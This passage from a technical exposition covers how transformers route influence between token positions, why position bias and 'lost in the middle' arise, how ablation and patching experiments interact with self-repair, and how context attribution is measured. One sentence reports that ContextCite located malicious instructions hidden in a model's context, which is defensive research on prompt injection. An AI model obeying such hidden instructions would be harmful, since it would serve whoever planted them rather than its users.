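The number $\kappa^{\ell}(j)$ is an upper bound on how much the layer can amplify a change already present at $j$. The number $\mu^{\ell}(j)$ is an upper bound on how much the MLP and its residual connection can amplify a change that attention brings in. The factor $c^{\ell,h}(j,i)$ depends on the sizes of the head's matrices and vectors and on the normalisation at $i$, and it accounts for influence through both the value and the key.

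With all these constants set to 1 and one head per layer, $g$ and then $h$, a change to "refund" gives bounds of 1, 0.8 and 0.3 at the three positions after the first layer. After the second, the bound at "please" is

$$0.3+0.1\times1+0.7\times0.8=0.96$$

Each of the three terms corresponds to a route from "refund" to "please". The change can move to "please" in the first layer (0.3), stay at "refund" until the second layer (0.1), or pass through "order" (0.56). If the attention weight from "order" to "refund" were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the last term would halve to 0.28. If every route contained a zero weight, both the bound and the first-order effect would be zero.

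In a real model the constants can be much larger than 1, and they multiply over dozens of layers, so the bound is more useful for ruling out influence than for measuring it. Xu and colleagues also proved that attention weights alone can't establish a lower bound on influence above zero. For any attention pattern, a head can have that pattern and pass nothing on, for example because its OV matrix is zero.

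One experiment measured the effect of removing pieces of text that programs had inserted into prompts for Qwen3-8B. A median of 71% of that effect traveled directly, in a single hop from the inserted text to a position that predicts the output. Adding two-hop routes, which pass through one intermediate position, did not improve a classifier that decides whether the output used a piece of text.

This supports using methods that look only at direct contributions, at least for prompts of this kind. But the 71% is a median over whole texts, and the share for a single token can be much lower. For instance, the influence of the earlier "B" in the induction example is entirely indirect.

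## Why the first and last positions have a structural advantage

Indirect routes favour some positions over others because a token at the start of a text can reach the final position through any of the positions in between, while the token at the final position has none to pass through. Position bias is a model's tendency to draw more on some positions in its input than on others, regardless of their content. Part of this bias comes from the causal mask and the residual stream, and researchers can calculate that part without considering the content.

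### Equal attention, unequal influence

Suppose each position attends equally to itself and to everything before it. With four tokens, the attention matrix is

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13&0\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{bmatrix}$$

After one layer, the final position contains an equal share, 0.25, of each token. In the second layer it reads four vectors that are already mixtures. All four contain some of token 1, but only the last contains any of token 4, so the shares of these two tokens are

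$$\tfrac14\big(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\big)=0.521 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac14\times\tfrac14=0.063$$

The residual connection works in the other direction, because it lets a position keep its own vector. If each layer outputs half the old vector and half the attention average, the final token's share after two layers rises to 0.391, and the shares form a U:

| Layers | Attention's part of each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
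|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.874 | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.129 | 0.459 |

With ten layers, an equal mix of attention and the residual path no longer gives a U, and the first token gets most of the influence. The U returns when attention supplies only a tenth of each layer's output. The shape therefore depends on the total mixing across all the layers. Huan and Yuan (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a more general model in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*. They find that neither the mask nor the residual path guarantees a U by itself.

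### Why attention alone favours the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the drift towards the first token occurs even when attention is unequal. If we trace influence backwards from the final position, one layer at a time, each step either stays at the same position or moves to an earlier one. Once the trace reaches position 1, it can only stay there. Softmax gives every permitted position some attention, so with enough layers the trace almost always ends at position 1.

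If the query, key and value matrices stay within certain bounds, no permitted attention weight falls below some minimum $\varepsilon$. After $L$ layers, the share of token $j$ is then at most

$$C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\big)^{L}$$

where $C$ is a constant. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit for token 11 shrinks by 10% with each layer. A sliding window slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. If the first few tokens can all attend to one another, as in models with a "prefix" mask, influence collapses onto that whole group.

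Position encodings can counteract the drift. One method, ALiBi, lowers each attention score by a fixed amount $m$ for every token of distance, so within a single layer nearby tokens get more attention. Over many layers, distant tokens benefit from having more routes. Wu and colleagues show that, up to constant factors, the influence of a token $x$ places back is

$$\binom{L+x}{x}e^{-mx}$$

which peaks near $x = L/(e^m-1)$. With $m = 0.5$, the peak is about 37 tokens back for 24 layers and 74 tokens back for 48. Rotary encoding has a similar effect under some simplifying assumptions, but its preference for nearby tokens is much weaker.

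Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight and report its label. When the answer was equally likely to be at any position in the training examples, deeper networks favoured early items more strongly. Accuracy was U-shaped only when the network had position encodings and the training examples put the answer at the first or last position, so this pattern depended on the data as well as the architecture.

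The theorem leaves out MLPs and residual connections. Without residual connections, it predicts that only the first token matters in a deep model, but this is not true of trained models. Wu and colleagues identified this mismatch as an open problem.

### The U shape before training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, adds the residual connections and studies a model with random weights. Before training, queries and keys are unrelated, so all scores are about equal and attention is close to the uniform matrix $M$. Write $x$ for a token's place as a fraction of the text's length. For a long text and attention alone, the density of influence after $L$ layers is

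$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{(L-1)!}\Big(\ln\frac1x\Big)^{L-1}$$

which grows without limit towards the start of the text. If attention supplies a fraction $\alpha$ of each layer, the density becomes

$$\rho(x)=(1-\alpha)^L\,\delta(1-x)+\sum_{r=1}^{L}\binom{L}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{L-r}\,\frac{1}{(r-1)!}\Big(\ln\frac1x\Big)^{r-1}$$

Here $r$ is the number of layers in which a route uses attention. The first term, a spike at the final position, covers routes that use the residual connection in every layer.

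With ten layers and $\alpha = 0.1$, the final token gets a share of 0.349. The density is 2.10 at 1% of the way through the text, 0.54 at the halfway point and 0.39 just before the end. Influence therefore falls until the second-last token and then jumps, so the right side of the U-shaped curve is only one token wide. The final token of a prompt is often a punctuation mark or a formatting marker. A spike there can't explain why a model would use a document near the end better than one in the middle.

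Chowdhury's term for the middle, a "factorial dead zone", fits the attention-only formula much better than the one with residual connections. With 24 layers, the attention-only formula gives a density of about $10^{-26}$ at the halfway point. Residual connections allow many routes with only one or two attention steps, which keep the density in the ten-layer example at 0.54.

To test the theory, Chowdhury took an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model and measured how much the final vector responded to a small change at each of 2,048 positions. The ranking of positions by this response had a correlation of 0.99 with the predicted ranking. Removing rotary encoding barely changed the pattern across positions, as expected, because rotating random queries and keys leaves their dot products just as random.

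The trained version of the same model also had a U-shaped profile. On 200 texts, the ratio between the highest and lowest influence was about 1,000, compared with 100 before training. Training also spread the high influence at the end over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens and added spikes where one document stopped and another began. The wide region of high influence at the end, which is the one that matters in practice, therefore seems to be mostly learned.

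The formulas leave out MLPs, normalisation and any effect of content on the attention weights. Ignoring content is reasonable for random weights but not for trained ones, so the evidence that the U shape persists after training comes from observing one small model. Chowdhury also notes that these sensitivities do not directly measure how accurately a model retrieves information.

### Mixing that differs between layers

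A theory of trained models needs to know how strongly each layer mixes. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, start from attention rollout but replace its half-and-half mix with a measured weight $\lambda_\ell$ for each layer:

$$R^{\ell}=(1-\lambda_\ell)\,I+\lambda_\ell A^{\ell},\qquad \lambda_\ell=\frac{\lVert X^{\ell}\rVert+\lVert O^{\ell}\rVert-\lVert X^{\ell-1}\rVert}{2\,\lVert X^{\ell}\rVert}$$

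Here $X^{\ell-1}$ is the stream before the attention part, $O^{\ell}$ is what attention adds, and $X^{\ell}$ is their sum. If the stream has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to it, the sum has length 10.2 and $\lambda_\ell$ is about 0.11. This is far from one half and close to the value that produced a U in the ten-layer table.

Under boundedness assumptions like those of Wu and colleagues, influence collapses onto the first token as the number of layers grows without limit exactly when the sum of all the $\lambda_\ell$ is infinite. A constant weight of 0.1 eventually leads to collapse, while weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do not, because they add up to 1. Residual connections alone are therefore not enough to prevent collapse. Real models have a limited number of layers, so for them the result mainly describes how far influence has drifted toward the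 first token by the last layer.

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their predictions with the measured influence of each token in 30 settings (ten models, each on three collections of text). They measured a token's influence as how much a small change to its embedding changed the probability of the predicted next token, averaged over many texts. For the main collection, they used 1,000 texts of 256 tokens each. The mismatch score is 0 when the predicted and measured profiles are identical, and 1 when one profile puts all the influence on the first token and the other puts it all on the last.

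| Mixing rule | Average mismatch over 30 settings |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.62 |
| Half attention, half residual | 0.60 |
| Measured weight for each layer | 0.09 |

They also scaled attention's contribution up or down in six models. In all 24 comparisons, the theory correctly predicted whether influence would move towards the beginning or the end.

Chowdhury objects that the theory takes its mixing weights from trained models, so its success can't separate the effects of architecture from those of learning. The objection is fair, though it applies less to the ALiBi models. For those, Herasimchyk and colleagues set every content-based score to zero and kept only the mask, the distance penalty and the mixing weights. The mismatch on the main collection was still only 0.03 for Falcon-RW-7B and 0.02 for MPT-30B. In rotary models, removing the content would also remove the position signal,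 so they used average contributions from real texts, which include learned patterns.

The theory has no MLPs and does not model normalisation separately. It also predicts an average over many texts, so it does not show where influence comes from in a particular prompt. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between average influence and retrieval accuracy to future work. Even if middle positions have little influence on average, a single head that attends sharply to the right sentence can be enough to answer a question. *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026) tries to address retrieval more directly by scoring whether the output of a simplified model recovers a particular source token, and aims to prove that this score is U-shaped across token positions.

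### The squeeze at the final position

The final position also has a disadvantage, because everything the prediction needs from the prompt has to fit in one fixed-size vector. Researchers who study graph networks call the resulting loss of information over-squashing. Barbero, Banino and colleagues applied the idea to decoder-only models in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024). Like Xu and colleagues, they derived an upper limit on a token's influence by adding up the attention weights along all routes. Early tokens have many routes to the final position, while the last token has only the one that stays in place.

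Barbero and colleagues also proved that a long text and the same text plus one more copy of its last token can produce almost the same final vector. If the effect of position encoding fades with distance, the two vectors become arbitrarily close as the text grows. This is compatible with the proof that different texts almost surely give different vectors, because two vectors can differ by less than a computer's rounding error.

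A similar loss can occur in a single head. Suppose the head attends equally to 599 ones and one zero, whose values are 1 and 0. The average is 599/600, or about 0.9983. The 16-bit number format that many models use has no value between 0.9961 and 1, so the average rounds to 1, the same result as without the zero. A head that attended mainly to the zero would avoid this loss.

Gemini 1.5 made errors of this kind when asked for the last digit of a long run of ones ending in a zero. It began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first. A hint to check carefully also helped, as did alternating ones and zeros. In Gemma 7B, the final vectors for two runs of ones that differed in length by one digit were almost indistinguishable at about 50 digits.

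Counting routes has limited power to explain the advantage. The upper limit doesn't measure actual influence, and its derivation treats attention weights as independent of the text. Barbero and colleagues themselves attribute the advantage of recent tokens to a preference learned in training. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a related bottleneck without counting routes. It models attention heads as channels that can carry only a limited amount of information, and this limit makes tasks that combine many parts of the input difficult.

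The simplest remedy is to change the prompt, as when adding a comma after every third digit kept Gemma's vectors apart. Models also learn some protection during training. In *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing*, Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues (2026) point to heads that attend sharply to one kind of token, which leaves most routes with almost no weight. Attention sinks and gates also reduce mixing.

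Other remedies change the model. Lee discusses "pause tokens", learned blank tokens that give the model extra positions for computation before it answers. Placing them at the end of the input helped more than placing them at the beginning, which fits the idea that late tokens have too few positions after them. Differential attention computes a second attention map and subtracts it from the first.

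Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, instead reduce attention to tokens whose information has probably already arrived indirectly. For a reading position $d$ and an earlier position $m$, they calculate

$$r_{dm}=\operatorname{sigmoid}(h_{d-1}\cdot h_m)$$

where $h$ is a position's vector, and lower the attention from $d$ to $m$ when this number is high. The vector at $d-1$ serves as a summary of what the intermediate positions already contain. The change adds no parameters, and Lee and Clark report better language modelling and retrieval. Similarity to the previous vector is only a rough sign of redundancy, though, since two vectors can resemble each other without one having passed information to the other.

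### "Lost in the middle" in trained models

The structural advantage is a starting point, and training can change how a model uses it. The best-known evidence of a U-shaped pattern in trained models is a 2023 experiment by Liu and colleagues. As Chowdhury recounts, they gave models a question with many documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through the prompt. Accuracy was high when the document was near the beginning or end and fell when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 and the Claude model of the time both showed a severe drop. The effect became known as "lost in the middle".

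Strong models now pass simple versions of this test. Google's *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer factual questions accurately wherever the fact appeared in the document, even when the document nearly filled the model's maximum input. But such tests are easy because, as the database company Chroma points out, they mostly require matching the words of the question to a sentence in unrelated text.

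Position still has a large effect on harder tasks in some models. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed school mathematics problems inside long prompts. Moving a problem from the end to the middle lowered accuracy by as much as 94 percentage points, though some models were barely affected. The amount and type of surrounding text also mattered, so position was not the only cause.

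Dilmegani's *VELC-Bench* tested whether recent commercial models could check a claim against a number in a long document, and its results show no advantage for material at the beginning. In results updated in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 92% on average and 91.2% on material at the beginning, and GPT-5.5 scored 88.1% and 85.3%.

The effect also depends on the task and on how one measures it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested a rule at five positions in the files that instruct coding agents and found no detectable U-shaped pattern, though the study could have missed a small one. *Lost in the Evidence?* (Parapar, 2026) showed that tests with too few questions can hide or exaggerate the effect of document order.

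Further training can reduce the dip without any change to the mask or the residual connections. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Hunyuan-A13B as it trained on long texts. At first, the model had the most difficulty with facts located 30% to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. This difficulty fell substantially as training continued.

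*Make Position Uninformative* (2026) used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, to make position matter less in six open models. Accuracy in the middle positions rose by up to 18 percentage points in Vicuna-7B, an older model. Average and worst-position accuracy improved in all 12 comparisons, and in three of them accuracy no longer varied with position by a statistically detectable amount. The architecture may make it harder for a model to learn to use the middle of its context, but it does not force accuracy there to be lower.

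Changing attention directly can also reshape the curve. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) found the familiar U-shaped accuracy curve in Qwen3 models of three sizes, then strengthened attention to the passages in the middle. This raised accuracy there, sometimes enough to turn the U upside down, and a more careful setting made the curve nearly flat. Strengthening attention to all passages equally sometimes deepened the dip slightly.

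## Testing contributions by intervention

A direct contribution describes an ordinary run of a model. To test whether the prediction depends on a position, researchers change part of the model's computation, let the rest continue, and compare the new prediction with the old one. What they learn depends on which part they change.

### What each experiment changes

Four kinds of change are common:

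- Zeroing a value makes a source position supply nothing but leaves the attention weights alone.
- Attention blocking sets a source position's score to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later positions, so the other weights grow until they sum to 1 again.
- Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the one from a run on another input.
- Path patching makes the same replacement, but only in what one chosen component receives from another.

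The head in the four-position example adds 0.91 to the logit of $w$. Removing each position in turn by the first two methods gives:

| Position removed | Attention weight | Output after zeroing its value | Output after blocking attention to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 2.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.905 |

Zeroing a position's value subtracts its direct contribution. Blocking the position also divides the sum of the other contributions by the remaining attention, which for position 2 gives −0.09/0.75 = −0.12. The two methods nearly agree for position 2 because the other three positions together contribute almost nothing, and rescaling a number close to zero hardly changes it. For position 1, they disagree even about the direction of the change, because only blocking redistributes position 1's attention to the other positions.

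The choice of intervention matters most for attention sinks. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes a model whose first token had become a sink with a tiny value vector. Zeroing that vector barely changed the model's error (from 0.01869 to 0.01867). Replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector raised the error to 0.50009, and removing the sink from the softmax also made the model perform worse. An experimenter who had only zeroed the vector might have concluded that attention to the first token served no purpose.

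Activation patching needs a second input. Suppose another prompt has a different word at position 2, with a projected value of 1.0 along $u_w$ instead of 4.0 and an attention score that is lower by 1.61. Patching only the value gives an output of 0.16. Patching only the key lowers the weight of position 2 from 0.25 to 0.0625 and gives 0.14. Patching both gives −0.05. The separate changes (−0.75 and −0.77) add up to −1.52, but the joint change is only −0.96, because reducing attention to a position lowers the output less once its value is small.

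The choice of second input also determines what the experiment tests. If the two prompts differ only in one name, patching preserves everything they share, including the grammar and the presence of a name.

In path patching, the analyst picks a sender, such as an early head, and a receiver, such as the query of a later head. The receiver gets the sender's output from the second prompt, while other heads between them keep their outputs from the first. Everything after the receiver then runs normally. This lets the analyst test one connection at a time, even when a head feeds ten later heads.

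### Direct and total effects

Changing one component usually changes the components after it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate two quantities. If an experiment replaces a component's output $o$ with $\tilde o$, then

$$\text{total effect} = z_w(\tilde o) - z_w(o), \qquad \text{direct effect} = z_w(\tilde o,\ \text{all else fixed}) - z_w(o)$$

To measure the total effect, the analyst lets later layers respond to the change, and to measure the direct effect, holds them at their original outputs. If the final normalisation is also fixed, zeroing a head's output at $t$ has a direct effect equal to minus the head's direct contribution. A head's output at an earlier position has no direct effect on the logits at $t$, because it can reach them only through another attention head.

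Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head has a direct effect of −1, but the MLP then stops subtracting, so the total effect is −0.3.

Later layers can reverse which of two interventions has the larger effect. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compared blocking the first token with zeroing its value vector in a model that controls a robot. Blocking changed the attention output more on average but changed the robot's final action less from all 15 starting states.

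### Which positions matter in factual recall

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used attention blocking, which they call attention knockout, to find out how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". For each of two models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), they took about 1,200 such prompts that the model completed correctly. They stopped the final position from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words, which express the relation. They blocked attention in 9 neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J.

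Blocking the relation words lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, in the middle and upper layers. The order was the same whether the subject came before or after the relation in the sentence. So the final position first receives information about the relation, and later about the subject.

Within the subject, the last token matters most. When Geva and colleagues left attention open to only one subject position in GPT-2, the prediction was usually preserved if that position was the last. Otherwise, it typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability. This follows from the causal mask, because only the last subject token can attend to the whole name.

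In the middle and upper layers of GPT-2, close to half of the 50 top-ranked tokens in the subject's vector were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject's position reduced this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for cancelling attention. In the cases where attention brought the right answer to the top at the final position, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. The attention output at the final position had the answer as its top token in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2%.

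The size of the 60% drop is less certain than its location. Blocking the first position lowered the probability considerably whatever token was there, and the subject often came first. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%. The first token is usually an attention sink, so part of the larger drop may have come from redistributing the attention it normally receives to the other tokens.

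Blocking a connection in one layer also doesn't remove information that the final position already received from the subject in an earlier layer, so the experiment blocked several layers at once. Blocking attention to the relation words in a single layer of GPT-2 had no significant effect, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that those words didn't matter.

Later work found that models differ in how they build the subject's vector. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the last subject token than the MLPs do. The last subject token remains important, but MLPs are not the main contributor there in every model family.

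### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the route that leads GPT-2 Small to "Mary" in the sentences where "John" appears twice. They worked backwards with path patching, using second inputs with the same sentence structure but three unrelated names. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, which led to the Name Movers. Then they looked for heads that affect the Name Movers' queries, and then for heads that supply values to those. The main route has three steps:

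1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and others, which are induction heads, attend to the word after it. Both groups write information about where the name appeared before.
2. At the final position, four heads attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and copy this information into the stream.
3. The information changes the queries of the Name Movers, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy "Mary" into the prediction.

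The second "John" therefore passes on information about the first, mostly its location rather than the name. Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the heads in step 1 so that they carried the wrong location for the first "John". This reduced the logit difference between the names by at least 88% as much as patching the heads in step 2 did. Patching in a different name at the same location had less than 8% of that effect.

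The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. When Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names, the model kept 87% of the original logit difference of 3.56. They used averages rather than zeros because zeroing gave noisy results and because later components may rely on a head's usual output as a constant.

If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When an added sentence mentioned Mary again, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John.

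A harder test showed that the account was incomplete. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared how the two behaved. They behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for sets that would make them behave differently found some for which the logit differences were up to 3.09 apart.

Removing all three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues named Backup Name Movers, began to write the correct name more strongly. They suspected that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues later found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, added that the backup heads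 also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed, so "Backup" describes only their role in these particular sentences.

### Relay positions in recent models

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found a similar relay in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images as well as text. The image is a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter. The prompt asks for the letter inside one of the shapes, such as the star, and ends with a colon, after which the model answers. Each experiment patches in activations from a second run with a different image and question. The researchers chose the pairs so that copying the answer, the panel's location or the requested shape would each produce a different letter.

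A group of 16 heads at the word "star" selects which panel the model reads. Patching in their outputs from a second run made the model read the panel selected in that run in 85.9% of cases, while patching 16 random heads did so in at most 0.1%. Much of this selection depends on the heads' queries and keys. Patching the queries changed which shape the model looked for in 81.0% of cases, and giving the heads the second image's keys changed where they found it in 83.1%.

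The location then has to get from "star" to the colon. Another 16 heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carry it there, and for these relay heads the values matter:

| Change to the relay heads at the colon | Result |
|---|---|
| Values from the second run, at all earlier positions | Reads the second run's panel location in 87.5% of cases |
| Values from the second run, at the shape word only | 47.3% |
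| Values from the second run, at the question mark only | 9.9% |
| Attention to the text blocked | Keeps its original answer in 7.8% of cases |
| Same block in equally many random heads | Keeps its original answer in 99.8% of cases |

Blocking shows that the model needs these heads. To test whether they are enough, Gandikota and colleagues let only the relay heads read the new location patched in at "star" and left the rest of the run unedited. The model followed the new location in 89.0% of cases. When they kept the patch at "star" but gave the relay heads their original values, the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases. An analysis of direct contributions would show that the letter comes from the image, but not the role of "star" in choosing the panel.

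Relaying also happens inside words. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split English words that are normally single tokens in Llama 2-7B into two pieces, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". They measured how well the model reassembled each word by comparing a late-layer vector at the second piece with the vector for the intact word. The match was close for some words and poor for others, such as "error" split into "err" and "or".

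These two splits end in the same piece, so the difference between them must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter patched the second layer's attention output at "or" from the successful word into the failed one. Across 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap to the successful word's vector. Patching three heads alone closed 39%. Patching the values at the first piece produced almost all of the effect, while patching queries, keys or attention patterns produced almost none. In this case the heads attend to the same position in both words, and the effect comes from the content at that position.

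When the pairs shared their first piece instead, patching attention closed only 1% of the gap and patching the MLP in the same layer closed 53%. Attention brings in the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second. In words split into more than two pieces, intermediate pieces can pass along information about the earlier ones, and the representation of the whole word again forms at the last piece. Attention and the MLPs had the same roles in twelve models from eight families, although in some models the process took up to ten layers.

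### Self-repair

The Backup Name Movers are an example of self-repair, in which later components partly make up for one that an experiment has removed. McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair in DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from other prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, changes in later layers offset about 70% of the reduction in the answer's logit. Part of this offset came from later attention layers that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the most likely token and now lowered it less.

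Rushing and Nanda looked at single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta z_w - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta z_w$ is the observed change in the logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found it for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes removing a helpful head even raised the correct token's logit.

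Some of this repair involves no other head or MLP. Removing a head often shortens the final residual stream, so normalisation enlarges everything that remains. With $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ for the divisor before and after,

$$\Delta z_w = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\Big) z_w + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% difference in the divisor offsets almost two fifths of the 0.51 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

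Self-repair probably also explains why Kamath and colleagues needed to edit fewer than half as many heads in the "Aunt Sally" experiment once they froze the other heads' attention. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to, because its query depends on earlier heads' outputs. Freezing the later head's attention weights prevents this. They left a fuller test to future work.

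Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later components were opposing the removed one all along. This is a simpler explanation than the one the word "repair" suggests, in which something in the model detects the damage and reacts. The researchers asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the signal for the answer. They then gradually changed this signal from its normal strength to the strength it has for the opposite answer, and measured the contributions of later components.

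If these components switched on only after damage, their contributions should stay flat and then jump. But 68 of the 81 components that Ahmad and colleagues tested changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the signal. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also changed linearly, and all seven opposed the signal. This is good evidence that such components already oppose the signal within its normal range. However, they tested the four larger models on only one task and read out the answer at one position. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation here, but the experiments replaced a signal with its opposite, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream vector the way removing a head does.

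### Making the results easier to interpret

Because of self-repair, removing one component at a time can lead us to underestimate what each does in the intact model. Self-repair can also distort rankings, since a head with good backups may appear less important than a weaker head without any. Repeated text in a prompt can have a similar effect. Rushing and Nanda consider the problem manageable when the aim is only to separate important heads from unimportant ones, because repair is usually partial and a few heads matter far more than the rest.

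One response is to remove components together. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how much the effect of removing a head grows when other heads have also been removed. On their indirect-object sentences, removing the three Name Movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The effect of removing both groups was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

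Their method ranked the eight known backup heads above most other heads, scoring 0.941 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. The basic circuit and the full model respond differently to losing the Name Movers, and adding their method's top eight heads to the circuit reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24. The original circuit, which includes the documented backups, had a gap of 0.30. On other groups of heads and other prompts, their method's ranking correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

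Researchers can also freeze anything that might compensate for a removed component. After removing the Name Movers, Gong and colleagues held the known backups at their original outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Holding the normalisation divisors fixed raised their method's score from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling had been hiding the backups rather than creating them. Freezing brings a measurement closer to the direct effect, which helps to find what a component contributed, but the measurement no longer shows how the model would behave without that component.

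The result of an intervention also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart, with a neutral value of 3. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement pushes it past the value for "false" instead of just removing its signal. On the false statement, it strengthens the existing signal. Ahmad and colleagues show that replacing an activation with an average or with one from another prompt also removes amounts of signal that vary from case to case. Matched pairs of prompts let the experimenter choose how much to remove.

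Controls help separate a specific effect from general disruption. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng added a vector to Llama-3.1-8B's activations to try to make it follow the system prompt over the user. When the system prompt specified a short answer and the user asked for a long one, the vector shortened the answer, as intended. But a random vector of the same magnitude also shortened it, and Zeng's vector still shortened the answer when the instructions were swapped so that the system prompt specified a long one.

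## How well the measures find the text a model used

Interventions on single heads explain how a model reaches one kind of answer, but someone who has given a model a long document usually just wants to know which parts of it the answer used. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which means finding the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which means finding text that supports it. Tracing influence requires the contributive kind. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, that sentence contributed to the statement without supporting it.

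### Removing text

The most direct test is to delete a sentence and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes. This leave-one-out test needs one run per sentence. ContextCite instead deletes random sets of sentences, giving each sentence an even chance of staying, and fits a linear model to the log-odds of the answer:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is kept and 0 if it is removed, $p(v)$ is the probability of the original answer, and $w_i$ is the sentence's weight. A sentence that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 has a weight of about 2.2. The fitting method sets most weights to zero because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a context, ContextCite ranked the hidden text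 first more than 95% of the time.

*TokenShapley* (2025) scores each token by its Shapley value, a weighted average of how much adding the token changes the result, taken over every subset of the other tokens. With 20 tokens, there are 524,288 such subsets for each token, and the number doubles with every token added, so an exact calculation soon becomes impractical.

### Gradients, attention and relevance

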